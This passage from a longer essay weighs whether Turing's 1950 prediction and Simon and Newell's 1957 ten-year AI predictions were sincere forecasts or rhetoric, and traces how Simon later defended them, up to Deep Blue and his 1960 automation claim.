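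The seventy-fifth anniversary of Turing's paper revived the argument. On 2 October 2025, a panel at the Royal Society's *Celebrating the 75th anniversary of the Turing Test* discussed the question "What did Turing mean?" *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*, in The New World, reports that the speakers at the meeting agreed almost unanimously that the test was pretty meaningless and always had been. Sarah Dillon, a professor of English at Cambridge, warned that Turing "was kidding quite a lot of the time" and that readers should be very cautious about what they take from the paper. The Cambridge Faculty of English's announcement, *Prof Sarah Dillon takes part in Royal Society event*, quotes the sociologist Bruno Latour, who thought the paper the most bizarre text ever submitted to a scholarly journal.

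Dillon's advice is sensible, but it does not identify which sentences to discount. Turing wrote, for example, that the statistical evidence for telepathy was "overwhelming", and he called the argument from extra-sensory perception against his view "quite a strong one". Many readers today would take this for a joke, and it may have been one, but we can't tell from the wording. Because tone is a poor guide in this paper, it is safer to ask whether Turing repeated a claim elsewhere, gave reasons for it, or said what would count against it.

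Gonçalves's *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) answers the critics at the Royal Society. Gonçalves grants that Turing had a sense of humour, but argues that Turing used irony as a method, in the tradition of David Hume, to present ideas that his contemporaries found strange and shocking. He sees the several versions of the game as concessions to different opponents, whereas other critics have seen careless design. He adds that Turing disapproved of passing by trickery. In a lecture of about 1951, Turing said that arranging a machine's education so that it automatically developed into an intended form would be "a gross form of cheating". If Turing had proposed the test as a joke, he would have had less reason to care how machines passed it.

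Gonçalves nevertheless denies that Turing was designing a practical experiment, and reads the imitation game as a thought experiment. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves 2024) extends this reading to the numbers in the prediction. He treats the 30 per cent of wrong identifications as rhetoric, expressing "in rough round numbers" what it would be like to live in a culture where people speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction. The forecast about the game would then restate the forecast about language.

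It seems doubtful that Turing's first forecast was a figure of speech about culture. He presented it as his belief about the "more accurate form" of the question. He then dismissed the original question as meaningless and wrote that "nevertheless" he believed usage would change. The "nevertheless" makes sense only if he was turning to a separate claim. The first forecast also includes a storage capacity and a five-minute limit, which would be strange details in a figure of speech.

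But even if Gonçalves is right, Turing would still have expected the change in how people speak by the end of the century. Gonçalves writes that Turing "envisioned a fifty-year project that ultimately took more than seventy", so he treats the fifty years as something Turing meant and got wrong. Turing could have been sincere about the date even if the test was a joke, or he could have proposed a serious test and guessed carelessly at when a machine would pass it. Knowing what kind of test he proposed would therefore not tell us whether he believed his prediction for 2000.

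### Turing's defence of conjecture

The best evidence of how Turing regarded his predictions is in the same paragraph, where he wrote that he believed "no useful purpose is served by concealing these beliefs". He called it a mistake to suppose that scientists move from one established fact to the next without being influenced by unproved conjectures. He thought no harm could result if it was clear which statements were proved facts and which were conjectures, and he considered conjectures of great importance "since they suggest useful lines of research".

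People can conceal only beliefs they hold, so this is a claim to sincerity. A propagandist could make that claim falsely, but Turing was also answering a complaint he expected, that scientists should not publish what they cannot prove. He would not have needed to answer it if he had been joking, and someone who cared only about winning converts would not have drawn attention to the lack of proof. In mathematics, Turing's own subject, a conjecture is usually a statement that its author thinks true but cannot yet prove. Calling the prediction a conjecture falls somewhat short of the literal reading, which requires him to have thought the event probable by the date. He did not say "probable" until his radio talk the following May.

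The last part of the comment supports the manifesto reading because it gives a reason for publishing a belief rather than for holding it. A conjecture can start useful research and still turn out false, so Turing had a motive to publish the prediction even if he was only moderately confident in it.

It is less clear how the date serves this purpose. At the end of the paper, Turing recommended starting with an abstract activity such as chess, or giving a machine good sense organs and teaching it English, and neither required a deadline. Perhaps a date makes the work more attractive, since a student is more likely to take up a problem she might live to see solved. Turing ended the paper by admitting, "We can only see a short distance ahead", which is surprising in a paper that contains a fifty-year forecast. It suggests that he was fairly sure where the research would lead but had not worked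 out how it would get there.

The same sentences support both the literal and rhetorical readings. Turing said that he believed the predictions and that he was publishing them to encourage research. These claims would conflict only if he had thought the date unlikely, and nothing in the comment suggests he did.

### Persuasion and belief

Turing did mark one place where he was merely trying to persuade. Near the end of the paper he compared the mind to an atomic pile, in which one incoming idea may die away or may set off a whole theory, and then to an onion, which may turn out to have nothing under its last skin. He wrote that these two paragraphs did not claim to be convincing arguments and were better described as "recitations tending to produce belief". Gonçalves reasonably takes this as a sign that Turing knew he was writing propaganda, but Turing applied the label only to the two analogies.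 In the next sentence he turned to the predictions and said that only waiting and doing the experiment could give them really satisfactory support.

If the date was propaganda in the bad sense, we would expect Turing to have been more doubtful in private. A letter he wrote in about June 1951 to Beatrice Worsley, a computer scientist, comes close to testing this. He told her that the difference between machine and brain was largely a matter of quantity and that any attempt to draw a sharp line between them would fail, so he believed in private what Gandy said he wanted the public to believe. But he also told her that the storage needed was "possibly more than we shall ever have", and that people might have enough of it but still fail to find "an appropriate programme".

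The letter is much gloomier than the 1950 paper, where Turing thought it unlikely that engineering would fall short. However, the letter is about calculating the behaviour of a brain from its nerve cells, which would take far more storage than five minutes of typed conversation. His worry about the programme applies to both tasks, since in the paper he called the problem "mainly one of programming". But he did not hide this worry from the public, since he had admitted much the same on the radio a few weeks before. The letter is some evidence that he wrote the paper in one of his more confident moods, as one would expect of propaganda, but not that he published a date he disbelieved.

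Gandy's description of the paper as propaganda does weaken the date somewhat. Turing was a great mathematician writing in a leading philosophy journal, but a paper written quickly to change people's minds gives us no reason to assume that he calculated his fifty years with care. It also makes it more likely that he left out doubts he would have admitted if asked. But he could have left out the date as well, without weakening any of his replies to Hartree, Polanyi or Jefferson. Instead he included it, called it a conjecture and told readers how to test it, which is easier to explain if he believed it.

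## Why did Simon and Newell give four predictions a ten-year limit?

Simon was 41 and Newell 30 when they made the predictions, and they chose a deadline that would arrive while they and most of their listeners were still working. Few of Turing's opponents could expect to live until 2000, the year in his prediction. Simon and Newell therefore risked more than Turing did if their date was wrong.

Simon presented the predictions on behalf of himself and Newell at the Operations Research Society of America's banquet in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Operations researchers use mathematics to help organisations make decisions, such as how to schedule a factory. The society's journal printed the speech at the beginning of 1958. According to the University at Buffalo's *Philosophy of Computer Science*, a course reading list, the history of Babbage's work fills the first three of the article's ten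 pages and the chess prediction is on page 7. The predictions therefore follow a long argument, which is the place to look for a reason for the ten-year limit.

### The argument before the predictions

Conversable Economist's *How Adam Smith's Idea of the Division of Labor Led to the Digital Computer* (2019) reprints a passage in which Simon told the diners that the real inventor of the computer was the economist Adam Smith, and that physicists and electrical engineers had little to do with it. A French mathematician, Gaspard de Prony, had to produce a vast set of mathematical tables, including the logarithms of the numbers up to 200,000, and realised he would not live to finish them. In a bookshop he opened Smith's *Wealth of Nations* at the chapter on how workers make pins by dividing the job into simple steps. He organised his clerks in the same way, in two workshops that checked each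 other's results. The tables later gave Babbage the idea that machinery could replace the clerks.

Simon said he liked this story because it gave "underdogs" from "soft" fields like his own something to boast about. He meant the history behind the joke, though nobody would have thought he literally meant that Smith invented the computer. The speech's light tone is therefore a poor reason to discount the rest of it.

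He then divided problems into two kinds. A problem is well-structured if people can state it explicitly and in numbers, and can solve it by a known and feasible method of calculation. All other problems are ill-structured. The important quantities may be words rather than numbers, as when an executive drafts a sick-leave policy. The goal may be vague, as when someone judges the quality of an educational system. Or there may be no feasible method of calculation, which Simon thought was true of most practical problems.

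Simon told operations researchers at their own banquet that their field had succeeded with well-structured problems but had "not yet made much headway" with ill-structured ones. Its work had more to do with the factory manager and the production-scheduling clerk than with the vice-president and the board. After this criticism, he said that researchers were finding out how people solve ill-structured problems by rules of thumb, and were learning to make computers do the same. He claimed that any large, fast computer could now be programmed to show intuition, insight and learning.

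Simon admitted that these were "very strong assertions" and that he could not give the detailed evidence in the speech. He also warned that successful heuristic programs were "still very few". One, by Oliver Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen, learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. The one he described most fully was the Logic Theorist, which he, Newell and Shaw had completed in 1956.

The Logic Theorist looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, the book in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, describe the program as working by trial and error, guided by rules of thumb. For example, it compared the point it had reached with its goal and chose steps that reduced the difference. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter, and for one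 of them it found a new, shorter proof. Newell and Simon named the program as a co-author of a paper they sent to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, which rejected the paper.

Simon also reported the work to Russell. The Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 80426* (2011) lists a letter of 9 September 1957, about nine weeks before the banquet, in which Simon sent him two more papers on the program. Simon evidently took the achievement seriously outside the banquet too. But Whitehead and Russell had proved these theorems decades earlier, and Simon was about to predict something much harder.

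### The four predictions and their qualifications

Simon set the ten-year limit in the sentence that introduced the predictions and repeated it in each of them. He based all four on work he had just described to the diners.

| Field | What Simon reported in 1957 | What he predicted within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Several computers know the rudiments | A computer is the world's champion, unless the rules bar it from competing |
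| Mathematics | A program finds proofs of theorems | A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem |
| Music | A computer at the University of Illinois composes, and a "competent judge" finds the result "aesthetically interesting" | A computer writes music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value |
| Psychology | The Logic Theorist is also being used to predict how people solve such problems | Most theories take the form of programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs |

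The qualifications make some of the predictions harder to meet and others easier. The Logic Theorist looked for proofs of theorems it was given, but the computer of 1967 was to "discover" a new and important theorem as well as prove it. The music had to satisfy critics in general, whereas one judge had been enough in 1957. The exception in the chess prediction protected Simon only if the authorities excluded computers. It may have been a joke, but it shows that he was imagining an official title and not just a strong program.

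The psychology prediction needs the most care because some reprints drop its last words. The version in Conversable Economist ends at "qualitative statements", and in that form it could hardly have failed, since most psychological theories were already qualitative statements. In the version that Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote, the statements must be "about the characteristics of computer programs". Psychologists would have had to describe the mind by describing a program, even if they didn't write one themselves. That would have been a great change in psychology, and it depended on persuading psychologists as well as on writing better programs.

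### How far Simon committed himself

Simon introduced the list by saying, "I am willing to make the following predictions". The phrase is weaker than "I am convinced", but it suggests that he knew he was taking a risk and accepted it. It would be an odd way to announce a goal, since a laboratory director with a target would say what he intends to do.

Simon based the predictions on "these developments", meaning the programs he had described, and on "the speed with which research in this field is progressing". Forecasters give reasons of this kind, and Turing gave none like them for choosing fifty years.

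Straight after the list, Simon denied that he aimed to shock the diners and wondered whether that was still possible in "an age of nuclear fission and prospective interplanetary travel". The Soviet Union had launched the first Sputnik only six weeks earlier. Speakers often deny that they want to shock when they know that they are about to, so the denial does not rule out the provocation reading. It also applied as much to what followed as to the list, since Simon went straight on to say that the world already had machines "that think, that learn, and that create". He may well have expected this claim about 1957 to shock the diners more than anything he had said about 1967.

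In his closing summary, reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019), Simon referred to "my speculations" and then reviewed "my argument". "Speculations" probably covers the predictions, although he could have meant only what came after them. If it does cover them, he was less sure than the "will" in each prediction suggests. He could still have thought the events probable, so the literal reading remains possible.

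### Could Simon have calculated the ten years?

Simon presented the predictions as an extrapolation, but he was looking ten years ahead on the basis of about three years' experience. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, he had learned to program only in the summer of 1954, and the Logic Theorist was about a year old.

A more basic difficulty is that predicting when research will reach a goal requires knowing how much work remains as well as how fast the research is moving. Nobody had measured how much work separated playing rudimentary chess from winning the world championship, or finding a shorter proof of an old theorem from proving an important new one. The programs Simon listed gave him some reason to think that progress was quick and would continue, but no reason to prefer ten years to twenty or forty.

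"Within ten years" is an outer limit, so Simon could have expected the music in three years and the chess champion in nine. It seems unlikely that separate estimates for chess, mathematics, music and psychology would all have come out at exactly ten. He may have started with ten years as a convenient period for looking ahead and asked himself what would happen in it. That is a sensible way to forecast, and Turing had treated his fifty years in much the same way. If Simon did this, he had a reason for predicting each event but no particular reason for choosing ten years.

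The literal reading is also ambiguous when someone makes several predictions at once. Suppose, for illustration, that Simon gave each of the four a 60 per cent chance, and that success in one made no difference to the others. He would then have thought each event probable, and would have expected two or three of them to happen. But the chance that all four would happen was

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13,

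or about 13 per cent. To think it more likely than not that he would be right about everything, he would have needed to give each one about 85 per cent. In fact the four were not independent, because he expected the same advance in heuristic programming to produce at least three of them. If that advance came, they would tend to succeed together, and if it didn't they would tend to fail together. So a sincere Simon need not have been certain of the whole list, although nothing in the way he presented it suggests that he expected any of it to fail.

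### A programme for operations research

Most of the support for the manifesto reading comes from the rest of the speech. Simon and Newell called heuristic problem solving "the next advance in operations research" in the title, and said in the summary that "the way is open to deal scientifically with ill-structured problems". Mirowski (2003) reports in *McCorduck's Machines Who Think after Twenty-Five Years* that Shaw similarly saw artificial intelligence as "a way of going beyond the limits of operations research".

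The speech as a whole was therefore a manifesto, whatever purpose the dates served. But the four predictions are strange goals for operations researchers, since none of them is about management. Simon had just explained that executives spend most of their time on ill-structured decisions, and he could have predicted that within ten years a computer would draft a company's sick-leave policy. Chess and theorem proving are ill-structured in his sense because no practical calculation settles them, and music is because its goal is vague, so they could have shown that heuristic methods work. But if Simon had wanted to recruit his audience with a deadline, a management problem would have been the obvious choice.

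The music prediction is especially hard to read as a goal, because people often forecast what other researchers will achieve but seldom set goals for them. Simon and Newell had their own theorem prover and were working on chess themselves. The Chessprogramming wiki describes a chess program that they developed with Shaw and ran on a computer called the Johnniac. The composing program was at Illinois, and Simon was unsure enough about it to add "I believe" when he said it used Palestrina's counterpoint.

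Simon also gave no date for the most ambitious claim in the speech, that machines would match the range of the human mind in a "visible future". Open Philanthropy finds his meaning unclear, but thinks he sounded optimistic that highly general systems would arrive in the next few decades. If he had been using dates just to make the programme sound exciting, this claim would have been the obvious one to date. He seems to have given dates only where he thought he could, which counts in favour of the literal reading.

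### A challenge to psychologists

The prediction about psychology is the one most likely to have been a provocation. It was a claim that most members of another profession would soon express their theories in a form that hardly any of them used. Gigerenzer and Goldstein write that psychologists heavily criticized the speech. But Simon made the prediction at a dinner for operations researchers and printed it in their journal, which was a poor way to provoke psychologists.

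When Simon and his colleagues did address psychologists, they were more conciliatory. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) appeared in *Psychological Review* in the same year as the predictions. It said that such a theory should predict how a problem solver will perform on particular tasks, explain which processes and mechanisms produce the performance, and predict the incidental things that happen along the way. A program can meet these demands because it can be run on the same problems as a person and their steps can be compared. Gigerenzer and Goldstein note that the paper stressed continuity with earlier psychology, and allow that this could have been a precaution against rejection, though Simon later denied it.

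The paper also used old words in startling ways. An "experiment" could now mean running a program, and the "subject" could be the Logic Theorist. Its authors were trying to change psychology, and the prediction in Pittsburgh fits that campaign. It could have been both a goal and a belief. Simon later recalled that from about 1961 he and his colleagues had money from the National Institute of Mental Health for computer simulation, and tried to recruit younger psychologists at Carnegie by telling them it was the wave of the future. Most were not persuaded. He was still acting on the idea behind the prediction with more than half of the ten years left, although that does not show that he still expected to meet the deadline.

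Simon and Newell also preferred an unprovocative name for their field, which suggests that they did not want to shock. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon*, Newell, Shaw and Simon preferred "complex information processing" to "artificial intelligence".

### Bellman's letter and the reply

The first printed challenge came from Richard Bellman, who worked at the RAND Corporation, like Newell and Shaw. He had introduced dynamic programming, a method for solving a problem by breaking it into a sequence of smaller decisions. His *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* reached the journal on 20 March 1958, about four months after the banquet.

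Bellman's mock advice to would-be prophets, never to make negative predictions, contains a serious objection. Someone who says machines will never do something may be refuted tomorrow, but someone who says they will can always ask for more time, so predicting success is an easy way to win a reputation. This is a fair complaint about undated optimism, including the "visible future". It applies less well to the four predictions, because Simon and Newell gave up the chance to ask for more time when they said ten years.

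Bellman also changed the predictions slightly in retelling them. He described the one about psychology as saying that most of the field would depend on computers. This is a different and easier prediction, because psychologists could depend on computers for their statistics without ever treating a program as a theory. He also wrote that a computer would dethrone the "current" chess champion, whereas Simon had said only that a computer would be champion, whoever held the title by then. These slips show how quickly the content of a prediction can change, even in the journal that had just printed it.

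His sharpest criticism was of the words "think", "learn" and "create". He called it "irresponsible" to apply them to machines without carefully stating what they meant, and he suspected mysticism. He was objecting there to how existing machines were described, not to the ten-year limit, but Simon and Newell took all his charges to be about "our predictions".

Simon and Newell answered the complaint about vocabulary by saying that they had used the words without special explanations because they meant by them "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans". They could have said instead that they had been speaking loosely to an after-dinner audience. They gave this literal reading within months, before they could know how the predictions would turn out. It covers the boldest sentence in the speech, which came straight after the predictions. It would be surprising if they had meant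 that sentence literally and the numbered list before it only as a figure of speech.

Simon and Newell's reply to Bellman is weaker evidence about the date. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, Simon rarely let a comment on his work go unchallenged, so this reply does not show that he cared about the ten years in particular. But he and Newell set out to answer three charges, and they put first the charge that the predictions were "incorrect." In 1958 that could only mean that the events would not happen in time, and people answer such a charge when they have made a forecast.

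## How did Simon defend the ten-year predictions later?

On 24 September 1998 the philosopher William Rapaport emailed Simon to ask where the chess prediction had appeared in print (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Rapaport and Simon, 1998). Simon pointed him to the 1958 article and called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He wrote that "placed in the equivalent position today" he would make them again "for the same reasons", and added, "Some people never seem to learn."

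The ten years had run out in 1967, but IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until sixteen months before the email. So Simon knew that at least one of the four predictions had come true about thirty years late.

By calling the predictions "highly successful" futurology, Simon was claiming credit for them as forecasts, not as slogans or teases. What he meant by "the equivalent position" is less clear. If he meant that he would take it knowing only what he knew in 1957, he was saying that the predictions had been reasonable, which a forecast can be even if it fails. If he meant that he would repeat them knowing how long chess would take, he must have had some purpose besides forecasting. "For the same reasons" favours the first meaning, because the reasons he gave in 1957 were the programs that already existed and the speed of research. But a reasonable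 forecast that fails is not "highly successful". To call the predictions that, he needed a way of counting the results in his favour, and he had offered several over the years.

### The date was "a bit short"

Pamela McCorduck interviewed Simon in the 1970s for *Machines Who Think*, her history of AI. In a later memoir, she recalled that he explained in the book, "not entirely convincingly", why the predictions had not soon come true. She was a friend who admired him and had come to accept the idea of thinking machines, so she had no wish to catch him out. She called the predictions "farfetched" and wondered whether his competitiveness had driven him to make them. That might explain his boldness, but it doesn't show that he was insincere, since competitive people often believe their own boasts.

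In 1983 Simon told a business club in New York that robotics had been "oversold a little bit" for the short run, though not necessarily for the long run. Staples (1983) reported the talk in *Computer Intelligence*. Simon was speaking of the general enthusiasm for robots and did not mention his own dated predictions. He used much the same argument when he defended the chess prediction.

Simon defended his chess prediction in March 1991, when he published his autobiography, *Models of My Life*. The New York Times printed a short telephone interview with him beside its review. The interviewer, Sarah Boxer, noted that no computer had become chess champion by 1967. "I still feel good about my prediction," Simon told her. "Only the time frame was a bit short." There was still no computer champion, and more than thirty-three years had passed since the banquet, over three times the ten he had allowed.

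Simon was treating the event as the real prediction and the date as a detail. The 1957 wording does not support this, since he put "within ten years" into all four predictions. Without a date, the chess prediction is only that a computer will be champion some day, and nothing could have refuted it. Simon could answer Bellman's complaint about optimists as long as he stood by the ten years, but he gave up that answer when he called them "a bit short".

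The reviewer, MIT sociologist Sherry Turkle, judged in *Dangerous Thoughts . . . And Machines With Big Ideas* (1991) that Simon did not make his large claims and predictions "in a spirit of hyperbole". She pointed out that he had made a similar claim in a letter to Bertrand Russell in October 1956, a year before the banquet, when he wrote that the Logic Theorist's proofs involved genuine discovery. But Turkle also thought that he saw his job as announcing a scientific revolution and left the caveats to others. On her account, he was both sincere and campaigning for a new discipline. She found that the autobiography barely acknowledged four decades of controversy over AI and attributed most of it to romantic resistance.

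### "Off by a factor of four"

Simon gave his fullest defence in a June 1994 interview with *Omni* (Stewart, 1994). When Stewart asked about AI researchers' rosy predictions, Simon replied, "Starting with mine." He listed all four and claimed that all but the chess prediction had come true within ten years, apart from a possible quibble about psychology. On chess he said he was "off by a factor of four", because it would take forty years instead of ten. When Stewart asked whether he ever admitted to being wrong, Simon said that he did so all the time, but that "on these things I wasn't wrong", except on chess.

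Simon gave the factor of four in 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, so it was a new forecast. People often quote it as if he had said it after the victory. An encyclopedia entry, *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, repeats it with no date, and also changes the prediction from winning the world championship to beating a grandmaster. Forty years from the banquet would be November 1997, and Deep Blue won in May of that year, so the forecast was right to within about six months. The delay ratio, the time an event took divided by the time predicted for it, was about 39.5 ÷ 10, or just under 4. The 1994 forecast was also much easier than the 1957 one, since by 1994 the best chess computer could look at 50 million positions before making a move.

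Whether Deep Blue fulfilled the 1957 prediction depends on how strictly we read it. A mailing-list post of October 1997, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, pointed out that no major chess organisation recognised the match as a world title match, though most people regarded Kasparov as the best human player. Simon seems to have had the official title in mind in 1957, but by 2000 he was saying "We already have a world champion chess player" without qualification.

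### The effort that never came

Simon also told Stewart that he had an "alibi" for the chess prediction. He had found the field so exciting that he expected "a huge increase in effort on computer chess, and there wasn't". This explanation makes sense only if he meant the date as a forecast, because if he had picked ten years for effect, he would not have needed to explain what went wrong with his assumptions.

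It is weaker as an excuse, because the 1957 text mentions only the speed at which research was already moving, not any increase in effort. All forecasts rest on unstated assumptions, and this one was not silly. But if the date depended on many people taking up computer chess, Simon was also predicting that they would, and he was wrong about that too.

Simon and Newell did not put in the effort themselves. Their 1958 chess program was weak, and a ten-year-old child once beat it. In *Allen Newell*, his memoir of his colleague, Simon (1997) complained that critics who enjoyed this story had misunderstood the program's purpose, which was to show that a highly selective search could produce intelligent behaviour. In the 1960s he and his student George Baylor wrote a program that specialised in forcing checkmate and never looked at more than a hundred choices. Simon told Stewart that they had been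 exploring how people played chess, not how a computer could play it.

This would be an odd way to pursue the ten-year prediction if it had been a goal for Simon and Newell's own laboratory. But Simon did care about the result. In a tribute reproduced by the Chessprogramming wiki, Baylor recalled that he chose visual imagery for his doctorate knowing that Simon would have preferred him to stay with chess, because Simon was "stuck with his prediction".

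Simon reportedly also gave a different excuse, that the computers were too slow. It comes from a mock dinner interview that Astrobiology Magazine put together from his earlier statements two years after his death. Vox (2003) copied the interview to a chess forum in *Article*. In it Simon says that he was "a little too far-sighted with chess" and that the machines of the time were too slow to do it. The magazine did not say where the remark came from, so it deserves little weight. If it is genuine, it is hard to reconcile with the alibi, since more programmers would not have helped much if the machines were too slow. They might have helped if some had built special chess hardware, as IBM did for Deep Blue.

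### Did the other three come true?

Simon's claim that three of the four came true depends on how he restated them.

| Field | Wording of 1957 | Simon's version in 1994 | Evidence he gave in 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | Critics accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | A computer composes music of aesthetic interest | Several professional musicians found it "aesthetically interesting" |
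| Mathematics | A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | A computer proves a significant theorem | None |
| Psychology | Most theories take the form of programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs | Most theories take the form of programs | His own program and "a number of others" are widely accepted |

To support his prediction about music, Simon had played records of two pieces composed by computer at the University of Illinois, the *Illiac Suite* and the *Computer Cantata*, to several professional musicians without telling them what they were hearing. This sensibly kept them from marking the music down because a machine had written it. But he did not say how many musicians he asked or what they thought of comparable music by people, and they may have been polite because a colleague had chosen the records.

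The larger problem is that Simon defended the prediction by a weaker standard than the one he had set. "I didn't say it had to be great music," he told Stewart, which is true, but he did say that critics had to accept it as having "considerable" aesthetic value. One judge had already found the Illinois music "aesthetically interesting" by 1957, so by the standard Simon used in 1994, a computer had more or less passed the test before he made the prediction.

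Simon named no theorem when he discussed the mathematics prediction, and Stewart did not ask for one. He also left out the word "new", which was the hard part of the prediction because the Logic Theorist was already proving old theorems in 1957.

Simon admitted that people "could quibble about the word *most*" in his prediction about psychology. His example was the General Problem Solver, a successor to the Logic Theorist that was not limited to logic. He and Newell got the main idea for it in the summer of 1957 from a record of one person thinking aloud while solving logic problems. That was only a few months before the banquet, which may help explain his optimism about psychology. The objection is more than a quibble, because the prediction would be false if psychologists accepted this program and several others but most of their theories still looked nothing like programs.

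A more generous defence would be that Simon's prediction came true in substance, because psychologists came to describe thinking as information processing. Simon would have had trouble using this defence himself, because he insisted that the programs were theories. In a letter quoted by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, he objected to their calling the idea of the mind as a computer a metaphor, and said that programs were as much theories as the differential equations of physics. By that standard, a psychologist who uses the vocabulary of computing without describing a program has not fulfilled the prediction.

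In 1994 Simon also forgot the second half of the prediction, about qualitative statements, which would have helped his case. So he does not seem to have reworded the predictions deliberately to suit himself. He was probably quoting from memory, and he remembered the predictions about music and mathematics as less demanding than they were.

### What Simon wrote when Deep Blue won

Simon commented on the match in August 1997, three months after it ended, in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997). The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan wrote the first half, and Simon wrote the second with the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata. They wanted to correct the impression that Deep Blue had won by speed alone, and did not mention the 1957 prediction.

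IBM had doubled the machine's speed in the year since an earlier match with Kasparov. Simon and Munakata argued that this could not account for how much better it played. At each turn Deep Blue had to follow up only about four or five moves on average. If the number of positions it can examine doubles, the extra depth of its search, counted in single moves by one player, is

log 2 ÷ log 4 = 0.5, or log 2 ÷ log 5 ≈ 0.43.

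The extra speed let Deep Blue search less than one move further ahead, but the grandmasters who watched all noticed that it played differently. Simon and Munakata concluded that most of the improvement must have come from better knowledge of chess, such as recognising that a bishop is worth more in some arrangements of pawns than in others.

Simon did not need this argument to defend the chess prediction, which did not specify how the computer would win. But the argument matters to his claim that he would make the predictions again for the same reasons. His main reason in 1957 was that computers were learning to solve problems selectively, by rules of thumb. If the computer had won through speed alone, the prediction would still have come true, but not for the reason he gave.

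The argument only partly supports Simon, because it concerns Deep Blue's improvement over a single year and does not show that the machine could have won without its speed. By Simon and Munakata's own figures, it examined about 18 billion positions in the three minutes allowed for a move, while a human player almost certainly never considers more than a thousand. Seirawan, a few pages earlier, credited the win to "brute calculating ability". Simon told an interviewer in 2000 that the machine did not play "in a humanoid way", though he still denied that it won by brute force.

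### Were the predictions meant to galvanise the field?

All the defences so far treat the predictions as forecasts and change what counts as success, by relaxing the date, adding a condition or lowering the standard. Only one defence moves towards the manifesto reading, and we have it second-hand from Hans Berliner, the chess expert who had laughed at the prediction. Berliner became a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon in 1969 and discussed the prediction with Simon in later years. He recalled that Simon "always said" it was important for science to make such predictions because they galvanised the field towards important goals, and that Simon would mention Leonardo da Vinci's drawings of human flight as another example.

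Leonardo is a poor comparison for a dated prediction. His drawings may have inspired people for centuries because he did not promise that anyone would fly within ten years. By Simon's own account in 1994, the chess prediction did not galvanise the field, since the huge increase in effort never came. In his memoir of Newell, Simon wrote that they had both believed in "propaganda of the deed" over "propaganda of the word", meaning that working programs would do more for AI than arguments with philosophers. Berliner is a small example, because he began to think of writing a chess program only after Richard Greenblatt at MIT had produced a good one. He did give Simon some credit, though, and thought that without people like Simon probably no one would have tried to build a program that played chess in a human style.

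Simon could have believed both that a computer would be champion by 1967 and that saying so would be good for research. "Galvanise" describes what he thought such predictions do, and Berliner did not report him saying that he had doubted the date. By the 1990s Simon could easily have told interviewers that the predictions were after-dinner provocations, and most people would have accepted it. Instead he argued for them one by one, including weak claims that he had to stretch. This is some evidence for the literal reading, but Stewart also reported that Simon admitted to taking criticism badly, so he may have defended the predictions stubbornly even if he had made them carelessly.

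In October 2000, four months before he died, Simon came closest to giving up forecasting. Spice (2000), in *CMU's Simon reflects on how computers will continue to shape the world*, reminded him of the chess prediction and asked when a computer would make a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize. Simon gave no date. He said he was "pausing to think if that's already happened" and described a program that had found Kepler's law relating the planets' distances from the sun to the time they take to orbit it. Asked later in the interview whether technology could be good or bad in itself, he said he was "less interested in questions of forecasting" than in the decisions that would put technology to good use. That month he also told a symposium that our task is not to predict the future but to design it. But he was talking about the next fifty years, and did not suggest that he had thought of the 1957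 predictions that way.

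## Did Simon forecast that machines would do all human work by 1980?

When Simon reviewed his predictions for *Omni* in 1994, he named only the four from 1957 and left out a much larger one, that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Taken alone, this sounds like a forecast of human-level AI and of machines that could do physical work such as laying bricks. Muehlhauser lists it among the most commonly quoted early AI forecasts, but he thinks that people who quote it exaggerate what Simon meant.

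### When and where Simon said it

Muehlhauser dates the sentence to 1960, so its twenty-year deadline was 1980. AGIRecord, a website that scores AI forecasts, dates it to 1965 and gives the deadline as 1985, but 1965 is the year Simon reprinted it, in *The shape of automation for men and management* (Simon, 1965).

It is harder to say which of Simon's 1960 works the sentence comes from. One candidate is "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", an essay he wrote for a symposium on the tenth anniversary of Carnegie's business school, where he taught. Anshen and Bach (1960) published the papers as *Management and corporations, 1985*, and the speakers' focus on that year may have added to confusion about the deadline. The other candidate is *The New Science of Management Decision*, which a blog post, *This week in The History of AI*, gives as the source.

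The blog post may well be right. In the passage containing the sentence, Simon mentions "some armchair analysis" of the jobs people will have in twenty years, but says he has no time to report it in detail. The thirty-nine-page essay on the corporation looks ahead twenty-five years and discusses the jobs at length, so the passage reads like a summary of the essay for a different audience. The date is 1960 either way, and the essay is the best guide to what Simon meant.

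### What was possible and what would pay

In the passage, Simon wrote that machines would "technologically" be capable of any work, but that "economically" people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that require flexible handling of rough surroundings. His examples were some kinds of manual work, operating machinery such as earth-movers, some problem-solving with no set procedure, and services that people have to provide face to face. He expected people to be "somewhat less involved" in an organisation's daily work and "somewhat more involved" in maintaining the system that did it.

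Simon had already separated the question of whether a computer could do a job from whether using one would make economic sense the year before. In *What have computers to do with management?* (RAND, 1959), he and Newell argued that, as programmers solved the technical problems, the choice between man and computer would depend less on feasibility and more on economics.

Muehlhauser finds it unclear that Simon was talking about human-level AI, because Simon thought people would keep a comparative advantage over the machines in many areas. But people can have a comparative advantage even over a machine that is better than they are at everything, though it is natural to expect a machine that could do any job to take every job.

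### A machine that is better at both jobs

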